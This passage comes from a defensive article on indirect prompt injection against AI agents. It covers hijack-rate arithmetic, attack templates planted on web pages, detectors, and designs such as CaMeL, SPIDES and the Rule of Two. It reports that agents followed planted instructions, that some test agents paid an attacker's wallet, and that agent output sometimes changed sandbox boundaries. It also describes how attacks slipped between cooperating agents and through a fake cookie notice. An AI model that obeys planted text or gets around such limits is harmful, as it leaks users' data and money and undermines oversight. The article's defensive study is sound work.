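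$N$ counts readings, not distinct pages, so if 1,000 agents each read the same poisoned page once, $N$ is 1,000. The success rate also has to cover every hijack the operator cares about. The competition's 0.5% leaves out hijacks that the agent's reply revealed. Including them raises the rate to roughly 2%, or about 2 expected hijacks per 100 readings.

### Attackers who discard their failures

The 0.5% rate is an average over all the participants' attempts, about 11,940 of which failed. A real attacker can test drafts on their own copy of the product and publish only one that worked.

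When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If all 100 poisoned pages in the example carry an attack that works half the time, the expected number of hijacks is 50. That is 100 times the earlier result for the same model and number of poisoned pages.

An attacker may find such an attack quickly. At a 0.5% success rate, the first success takes 200 attempts on average, and the victim sees none of them. The attacker then has to repeat the successful attempt a few times to check that it wasn't luck.

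A 50% rate may still be too high for attacks on strangers. The reruns used the same conversation and task each time, whereas a stranger's agent may be doing something else when it opens the page. Most people who plant instructions may not test them either. But a few who do can account for most of the risk. If only five of the 100 pages carry an attack that works half the time, and the other 95 succeed at 0.5%, the expected number is

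$$5\times0.5+95\times0.005\approx3$$

and those five pages contribute 2.5 of it.

### When the same attack is on every page

A year's total can be far from the average of 50 hijacks if the attacks succeed or fail together. If the 100 pages carry unrelated attacks, each with a 50% chance of success, the total will usually be between 40 and 60. If they all carry the same universal attack, which works either on every page or on none, the total will be 0 or 100.

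Statisticians measure this effect with the correlation $\rho$ between outcomes, which is 0 if the attacks succeed independently and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. For $n$ attacks, the variance of the number of hijacks is

$$\mathrm{Var}(H)=np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

With $n=100$ and $p=0.5$, the standard deviation is 5 at $\rho=0$ and 50 at $\rho=1$. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises it from 5 to about 17.

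Real attacks are often copies of the same template. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) collected 15,387 planted instructions from web pages and server responses and found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The most common template appeared on 2,722 pages. In the competition, successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants found templates that worked across many tasks.

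A year without hijacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because resisting 1,000 copies of one template is closer to passing one test than 1,000. A company that runs the same model in all its agents should plan for many hijacks in the same week, even if its expected number for the year is below one.

### A detector's false alarms

Suppose the company now adds a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages. These rates are also illustrative. On the same million pages:

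| | Poisoned pages | Harmless pages |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real because harmless pages vastly outnumber malicious ones, even though the detector rarely flags a harmless page. At one minute per alarm, a person would need about 168 hours to review them all. If the agent skips flagged pages instead, the company loses 1% of what its agents would have read, which may be acceptable for research but not for customer email.

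The detector misses ten attacks, so the expected number of hijacks falls from 50 to 5 if each attack works half the time. This assumes that the attacks it misses are no more likely to work than the ones it catches. An attacker who also tests against the detector will plant only text that passes it, and the expected number will go back up to 50.

A far more selective search has the same problem. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion pages for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The search wrongly flagged about one page in 112,000, a false alarm rate more than 1,000 times lower than the detector's in the example. Yet more than half of the flagged pages (10,674 of 20,350) were harmless. Many false alarms in such searches come from people writing about security. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani points out in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* that articles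 explaining prompt injection quote the same phrases that attackers use.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the real detections and dismisses 99% of the false alarms, 81 real detections and about 100 false alarms remain, which a person could review in an afternoon. Google took this approach in a survey it published in April 2026. Software first searched web pages for known phrases, Gemini then checked whether the text fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

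### What people have planted on the web

The survey by Khodayari and colleagues gives the best available estimate of how many web pages are poisoned. They examined about half of an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one in 124,000. This is a lower bound, because their phrase search misses encoded attacks, most languages other than English, attacks worded in new ways, and sites that show the attack only to AI agents.

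Most of the instructions don't seem intended to steal from anyone. The next table covers all 15,387 instructions, including some from two other sources. An instruction can have more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system's output, for example with random numbers | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
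| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Site owners had placed about 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample. Comments and other posts by users, the category closest to the hotel review, contained 220 instructions on 127 pages. That count may understate how common such instructions are in reviews, since Common Crawl misses much of what people post behind a login. It also doesn't include private email.

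Google also used Common Crawl and found mainly pranks, attempts to promote businesses and requests that AI systems stay away. It saw a few attempts to steal data or delete files, most of which looked like experiments by individual site owners. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the number of cases, so the increase doesn't show what share of pages were malicious.

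Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a more threatening mix in its own monitoring data. In a March 2026 report, it classified 14.2% of the cases it found as attempts to destroy data, although the largest group (28.6%) only tried to make an AI produce irrelevant output. One scam advertisement contained 24 injections telling an AI reviewer to approve it, some of them encoded more than once. Such encoding was unusual, since about 85% of the techniques for overcoming a model's safeguards were social engineering in ordinary language. However, researchers may also have missed encoded attacks more often than plain ones. Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages it checked, so its percentages don't show how common attacks are.

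Forcepoint's ten payloads, which Sewani published in April 2026, range from a request for a poem about corn to an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal. Others instruct the agent to provide an API key (a credential for using a software service), delete what looks like a backup folder or go to a site's administration page. The PayPal page is also among Unit 42's 12 published examples, so the two reports' cases overlap.

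Intent is hard to judge from the text alone. Sewani considers the PayPal instruction a weapon "intended for immediate execution" because it specifies the amount and every step. The API key instruction also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the answer in a hacking puzzle, so whoever wrote it may only have wanted to stop people from cheating. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Sewani thinks that templates shared between sites point to organised tools.

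### Attempts without confirmed victims

These surveys count planted instructions, not hijacks. Sewani writes that every case ends with a real-world action, but he doesn't document any agent that carried one out, or any victim. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case of an attack like the one in the scam advertisement fooling a deployed ad checker.

The closest thing to evidence of a theft comes from the security company Zscaler. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a website that pretended to offer a Python library and carried hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a licence fee of 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. Zscaler gave a test agent a payment tool and ran it with 26 different models. Four paid, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The attacker's real wallet had received some payments, but none of the amount the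 site requested. The site also asked human visitors for money, so even a matching payment wouldn't have proved that an agent made it.

The lack of confirmed victims is only modestly reassuring. Researchers who scan web pages can't see what agents do after reading them, and an agent's final reply often doesn't mention the hijack. A payment of a few dollars could easily go unnoticed. Zscaler suspects that the attacker chose small sums to stay under agents' spending limits.

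### Whether test rates overstate the risk

One objection to all these calculations is that attackers in a laboratory know more than real ones. The competition's participants could see the agent's whole conversation, but a real attacker might first have to find out the name of a tool or the ID of an email.

Tests with instructions from real web pages support this objection. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 such instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, in four formats. Closed models such as GPT followed the planted instruction in 0.6% of trials, and small open models did so in 4.2%. The models had no tools, so following an instruction usually meant writing the wrong thing.

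The page's format also affected the rate. Models followed the instruction 3.9% of the time when they received the page as plain text, but 1.1% of the time when they received its HTML or a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. Plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden from human readers. The HTML was often too long for the models and caused errors in 20.3% of trials, compared with 3.5% for the snapshot, so an operator who feeds an agent plain text could try snapshots instead.

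The objection is weaker for popular products and simple goals. Anyone can open an account with a widely used agent, give it a likely task and watch which tools it calls. The hotel reviewer only needs to guess that some readers will use an agent with access to email, because the agent can find the traveller's confirmation number itself. The competition also gave each attack a single turn, while a real attacker may be able to send a series of emails.

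Combining the survey's figures with the invented ones gives a wide range of results for a million pages:

| Share of pages poisoned | Success rate | Expected hijacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 124,000 (web survey) | 0.6% (real instructions, closed models) | 0.05 |
| 1 in 124,000 (web survey) | 50% (attacks tested in advance, illustrative) | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 (illustrative) | 0.5% (competition, Opus 4.5) | 0.5 |
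| 1 in 10,000 (illustrative) | 50% (attacks tested in advance, illustrative) | 50 |

The first row is a reasonable guess for an agent that summarises ordinary public pages today, and most of those hijacks would just put nonsense in a summary. It is a poor guess for an agent that reads email or reviews, because an attacker can choose the target and send as many messages as they like. None of the surveys measured the share of poisoned messages in an inbox.

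An operator can estimate the share of attacks by checking a sample of what its agent reads, but a small sample gives only a loose upper bound. If a reviewer finds no attacks in 1,000 randomly chosen messages, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That is 30 times the share in the last row, and if attacks work half the time, it would mean about 1,500 hijacks per million messages. In that case, the operator may find it easier to limit the loss from each hijack than to predict the number of hijacks.

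## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

An operator can't know how often an agent will be hijacked next year, but can decide in advance what a hijacked agent can do. The operator can then focus on how much harm a hijack could cause rather than how often planted text fools the model.

A system-level rule limits the harm a hijacked agent can do by restricting its tool calls rather than the text it reads. For example, the program around the model might run only the calls in a permitted set. Planted text can still change which call the model proposes, but the program won't run a call outside the set, whether the attacker wrote plain English, encrypted the instruction or copied a universal jailbreak template. It is hard to choose a set that excludes the harmful calls and still leaves the agent useful.

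Such rules also allow a harsher test. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim et al., 2026) tested defences for browser agents by letting the attacker choose the model's output whenever the model had read anything untrusted. No jailbreak can give an attacker more control over the model than that, so the result depends on the rules and not on the attacker's skill at writing prompts. An operator can run a simple version by replacing the model with a script that proposes the most harmful calls it can and checking which ones the program runs.

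### Asking the user first

The least strict design lets the agent propose any action but requires the user to approve consequential ones. This protects the user only if the program recognises which actions are consequential, asks before taking them and accurately shows what they will do. Manus, for example, warned its user only after it had run the code in the email. The approval request should show the recipient and message taken directly from the tool call, because a hijacked model could describe them misleadingly.

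The user must then notice the harmful request among the harmless ones. In tests by Zverev and colleagues, their defence produced 1.84 approval requests per completed task. Someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would see about 37 requests a day. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, this person would approve harmless ones for about nine months, on average, before the first attack. The researchers assumed that the user always distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, so their results don't account for user mistakes.

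Willison (2025) points out in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that even careful people make mistakes, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing attack while jetlagged.

A software flaw can also bypass the user. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found one in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The extension ran any of nine built-in tasks in response to a click, without checking that the click came from the user. Another browser extension could forge the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", this happened silently. The attacker needed an extension on the victim's computer but no planted text.

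### Restricted accounts and destinations

An agent needs fewer approvals if it lacks dangerous powers. The operator can give it an account with access to only one mail folder, a read-only credential, or a payment card with a low limit. These limits hold as long as the mail server or bank enforces them and the agent has no other credentials.

A sandbox does the same for files and programs. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes two examples. The agent software OpenClaw can run tool calls in separate containers, though its documentation describes this as "not a perfect security boundary". Another tool, nono, uses the operating system's kernel to block access to sensitive files and keeps credentials out of the agent's memory.

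Limits on network destinations make stolen data harder to send out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* presents ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode as a setting for higher-risk users. The setting disables some tools regardless of the model's output, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks*. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page claims only that the setting reduces the risk of data theft, and acknowledges that users lose some useful features.

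Google's Chrome browser limits its agent to sites relevant to the task. CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome* says that each task has one list of sites the agent may only read and another where it may also act. Such limits matter because a hijacked agent can carry data from one site to another, which browsers normally stop one site's code from doing. University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* demonstrates this theft with ChatGPT Atlas. It also reports that the preconditions exist in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, provided that an injection succeeds.

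Site-based limits can't stop a theft that stays within one site. If the hotel agent is allowed to use a travel site where the traveller has an account, it could post the confirmation number there in a public review. Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard, a defence that requires approval when data moves between sites. When the attacker chose the model's output, 53–73% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the model.

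Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, raised a broader objection in June 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he said that allow-lists, which list the commands or sites an agent may use, had sometimes made attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed. He also said that in other cases an agent's own output had changed the boundaries of its sandbox. The article gives no details of these incidents, but both problems are plausible. For example, an agent that is allowed to run Python can do nearly anything a Python program can do.

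Fogel's objection is strongest against lists that approve whole tools. A list that allows email only to the traveller's spouse restricts an attacker much more than one that allows all email. The operator should also store the list and the sandbox settings where the agent can't edit them.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against letting one agent combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent fetch the private data and send it out. The hotel agent has all three because it reads the traveller's mail, reads strangers' reviews and can send email.

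Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such flaws, including Slack, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT. Vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data left by. But he warns that no vendor can do this for users who combine tools from different suppliers.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

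- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

A person or some other reliable check must supervise an agent that needs all three properties. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it also covers actions such as deleting a file.

The operator of the hotel agent could drop any one of the three. Without A, the agent would read no reviews and could hardly compare hotels. Without B, it would run in a fresh session with no access to the mailbox, and the traveller would type in the price and dates. To limit C in a similar travel assistant, Meta suggests having a person confirm every booking or payment and letting the agent open only web addresses that came from trusted sources. The agent then couldn't leak the confirmation number by building a web address that contains it.

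An agent may also switch between combinations. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Starting a new session helps only if saved memory doesn't carry planted text into it, as it did in Greshake and colleagues' assistant. *SPA* (2026) addresses this by attaching security labels to stored data and preserving those labels across requests.

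Fogel called the trifecta and the Rule of Two "helpful heuristics" rather than complete defences, and said research had shown that attacks can work with only two of the trifecta's three properties. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't identify the research, but such attacks are easy to construct. An agent that reads untrusted pages and can write to a shared folder could delete the folder's contents without access to private data. An agent that reads private mail but can't send anything could still give its user a false summary.

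Meta says its rule doesn't cover misinformation in the agent's answers or users who blindly confirm a warning. The trifecta covers only the theft of private data through planted text, which does require all three conditions. The operator still has to recognise every way data can leave, and Willison notes that loading an image can be one.

### Fixing the plan before reading

Dropping a property removes a capability for the whole session. Another approach keeps all the capabilities but stops planted text from deciding how the agent uses them. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), all deterministic defences share this idea: the agent makes no decisions based on untrusted data.

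One way to limit a hijacked agent is to have the model write a complete plan from the user's request before it reads anything from outside. If the plan has no step that sends email, a review planted on a web page can't add one. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that this fails if a model still decides how to carry out each step while looking at the live page. A step such as "find the better hotel" is so open-ended that a planted review could still steer the agent. The plan therefore has to be a program that specifies the tool calls.

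Some steps, such as finding a price in a paragraph, still need a model to understand text. In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Its answers go into variables that the privileged model can refer to by name but can't read.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a weakness in this design. If the traveller asks the agent to email the rival hotel at the address on its page, the quarantined model has to extract the address. The planted review could make it return the attacker's address instead, and the agent would then follow the original plan but send the email to the attacker.

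### How CaMeL handles the hotel request

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds tags called capabilities that record each value's source and who may read it. A custom interpreter, which executes the plan line by line, attaches these tags to every value and passes them on to anything it computes from that value. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy.

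For the traveller's original question, this would work as follows:

1. The planning model receives only the traveller's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the booking email, extracts the price and dates, fetches the rival hotel's page, extracts its price and rating, and compares the two.
2. The interpreter runs the mail search and stores the booking email in a variable. Its tags show that it came from the mailbox and that only the traveller may read it.
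3. The quarantined model extracts the price and dates, which inherit these tags.
4. The interpreter fetches the rival hotel's page and tags it as untrusted. The quarantined model reads the page, including the planted review, and has to return a price and a rating. It has no email tool. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection at this point can only alter the value of a variable.
5. The interpreter compares the hotels and shows the traveller the result. No line of the program sends email, so it doesn't forward the booking.

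Even in this simple task, the agent has to send the rival hotel the traveller's dates, which came from a private email, to get a price for the right nights. Either the policy must allow this or the agent must ask for permission.

Suppose the traveller also wants the agent to email the rival hotel and ask it to match the price. The program then contains a call to the email tool, and the review might supply a false address. The address comes from an untrusted page, so a suitable policy makes the interpreter ask the traveller before sending the email.

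A policy can also check the content. If a message $m$ depends on the values $v_1,\dots,v_n$, and $R(v_i)$ is the set of people who may read $v_i$, then the people who may read the message are

$$R(m)=\bigcap_{i=1}^{n}R(v_i)$$

Only the traveller may read the booking email, so a message that quotes it can't go to anyone else without approval.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call CaMeL's central guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that the agent follows a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text can influence which of the program's existing branches the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. The guarantee assumes that the interpreter works correctly and that the request can be trusted. If the traveller pastes the hotel's reviews into the request, the planning model also reads the instruction planted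 in them.

How well the data is protected also depends on what the tags track. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that tags that follow data but not control flow don't protect every plan. For example, a program might send the hotel one fixed message if the traveller paid more than €200 and a different one otherwise. Neither message contains the price, but the hotel learns something about it from which message arrives. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent this leak. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes more generally that such a guarantee covers only what the system tracks, and that the tracking is rarely complete.

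### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped develop CaMeL, tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several cooperating agents. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. They set no policies on data, so the reduction came from the fixed plans alone.

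Two older models account for most of the improvement. The attack success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% on GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the benchmark couldn't show any benefit for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against treating its 0% attack success rate as evidence of general robustness.

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all used the same gap between agents, where untrusted data from one agent became a trusted instruction to another. In the researchers' own demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent reads the database, which contains a planted instruction. A coordinating agent then includes the summary in its request to a third agent that sends messages. Each agent follows its own plan, but the third treats the whole request as trusted,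 so its planning model reads the planted instruction and adds an email to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass data separately from instructions, in variables that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. No attack succeeded against this version.

CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The fix for multiple agents lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of it, so the researchers had to add descriptions of each tool's output format.

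### Bringing strict rules to the browser

These designs suit agents whose tools each do one known thing. But a browser agent can use the same click tool to follow a link or delete an account, and it often has to open a page to find out what it can do there. Researchers have tried several ways to address this in 2026.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for whatever might appear on the screen. The resulting plans averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo. They report that the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models when allowed five attempts at each task. This figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently completed without the defence. With the defence, the agent completed 62 of them within five attempts and 31 on the first.

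*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baya, an agent that uses a documented set of operations for each website instead of the screen. The researchers built these sets by hand, and Baya writes its program from them before it opens the site. It completed 77.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.7% for a conventional agent that could also use website interfaces, and no attack in the security test succeeded. It took about 327 seconds per task, nearly four times as long as the conventional agent. Someone would also have to build and maintain a set of operations for every site the agent visits.

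SPIDES lets the agent plan as it goes but hides untrusted text from it. The agent would see the hotel's name and price, but a placeholder instead of each review. The agent can ask a quarantined model about the hidden text, or reveal the text to itself. Once the agent reveals a review, the software treats all the agent's later decisions as untrusted and asks the user before any consequential action on a trusted site.

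In a test on 28 simulated websites, SPIDES stopped every attack, even though the attacker controlled the model's output. Agents using it completed 67–86% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. The guarantee assumes that site owners label their content correctly and that users trust the right sites, have accounts only on those sites, and judge each approval request correctly. If a travel site labels its reviews as trusted, an instruction planted in a review reaches the agent.

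Chrome has already adopted part of this approach. Before the agent acts, a separate Gemini model checks whether the action serves the user's goal and can veto it. Google Cloud says this checker is "partially inspired" by CaMeL. As 9to5Google explains, the checker receives only a description of the proposed action, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. But the checker still relies on a model's judgement, and a web address in the description may contain words the attacker chose, so it reduces the risk without eliminating it. Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use and, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, asks users to confirm some actions.

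### Why the open web is difficult

A general browsing agent is useful because it can read a page it has never seen and decide what to do next. Strict designs restrict this ability. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) quotes researchers who acknowledge that their patterns prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) argues that strict isolation severely limits an agent's usefulness because the agent can't look at the page.

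Chow and colleagues are more optimistic, citing an analysis of WebArena, a standard set of web tasks. It found that a program written in advance could handle every task. In 81% of cases the program needed no model while it ran, and in the other 19% it needed one only to interpret text. But the analysis assumed that every site had a complete, trusted set of operations, and most real websites don't offer one. Benchmark tasks also tend to have clear goals, whereas a real user may make a vague request such as "sort out my trip".

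Some requests require an agent to follow instructions from outside content. If a user asks an agent to open an email from the boss and do whatever it says, the email has to determine what the agent does. The only way to allow this and still guarantee that the email won't cause a harmful action is to limit which actions the agent can take.

### Harm within the rules

An agent that follows its plan can still do damage. The planted review could make the quarantined model report a false price, and the traveller would then book the worse hotel. Chow and colleagues give the example of a seller whose text tricks an agent into buying a counterfeit product. The user asked for a purchase, so the plan contains one. Baya doesn't try to prevent this kind of attack.

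An attacker can also exploit the branches that a plan has to include. Many websites show a cookie notice, so Foerster and colleagues' agent plans to find and close it. The researchers put a fake notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. They then added checks by other models, but some attacks still got through.

Policies can be wrong too. Someone has to decide who may read each kind of data and which recipients are safe, then keep those decisions up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies. If a policy is too strict, users face more approval requests and are more likely to approve them without reading them. A policy that is too loose allows data theft even when the interpreter enforces it correctly.

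### Choosing limits for a task

The right limits depend on what the agent needs to read and change. The table starts with tasks that need few powers. Several of its limits follow examples from Meta.

| Task | Main limits | Harm that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Research on public pages | Fresh browser with no logins or private files | False statements in the report |
| Summaries of private email | No sending, and no loading of links or images | A summary that hides or distorts a message |
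| Comparing hotels with a booking | Plan fixed before reading, no email tool | A recommendation of the worse hotel |
| Coding on internal systems | Only material from approved authors | Malicious code from an approved author's account |
| Replies to email | Known recipients only, or approval of each draft | Private details sent to the wrong contact |
| Payments | Payee and amount from the user, daily limit, approval | A payment to a fraudster whom the user trusted |

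A daily limit on an agent's total payments caps each day's loss even if every other protection fails. A limit per transaction isn't enough, because an attacker can request many small payments.

An operator who wants one agent for all these tasks can start a separate session for each and give it only the powers that task needs. If a task needs open browsing, private data and the power to act, and nobody has time to check each action, the safest choice is not to automate it.

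### After a hijack

When operators suspect a hijack, they should first stop the agent, end its logged-in sessions, and cancel its passwords and access tokens at the services that issued them, because an attacker who has copied a token can use it without the agent. Fogel recommends credentials that expire quickly, which limit the damage before anyone reacts. He also wants monitoring and stop mechanisms that work as fast as the agents do.

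Investigators next need to trace what the agent did, using the log of tool calls, including recipients and content, and a copy of what the model had read before each call. They should then look for other agents and sessions that read the same page. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a March 2026 survey, found that web agents kept browsing records for later review but that none of the systems it covered paired these logs with automated detection. A hijack may therefore go unnoticed until someone reviews the logs.

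The operator can restore a deleted file but can't take back a leaked booking email, so the best remedy there is to warn the traveller and ask the hotel for a new confirmation number. The operator also has to delete any memory or saved file that contains the planted text, or the agent may read it again. The team should then work out which rule would have blocked the harmful call even though the model proposed it.

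Before restoring access, testers should replay the original attack, run an adaptive test against the new rule, and propose the harmful call to the program directly, without any planted text. If the program still runs the call, the repair has only changed what the model reads, and another attacker may succeed just by rewording the attack.
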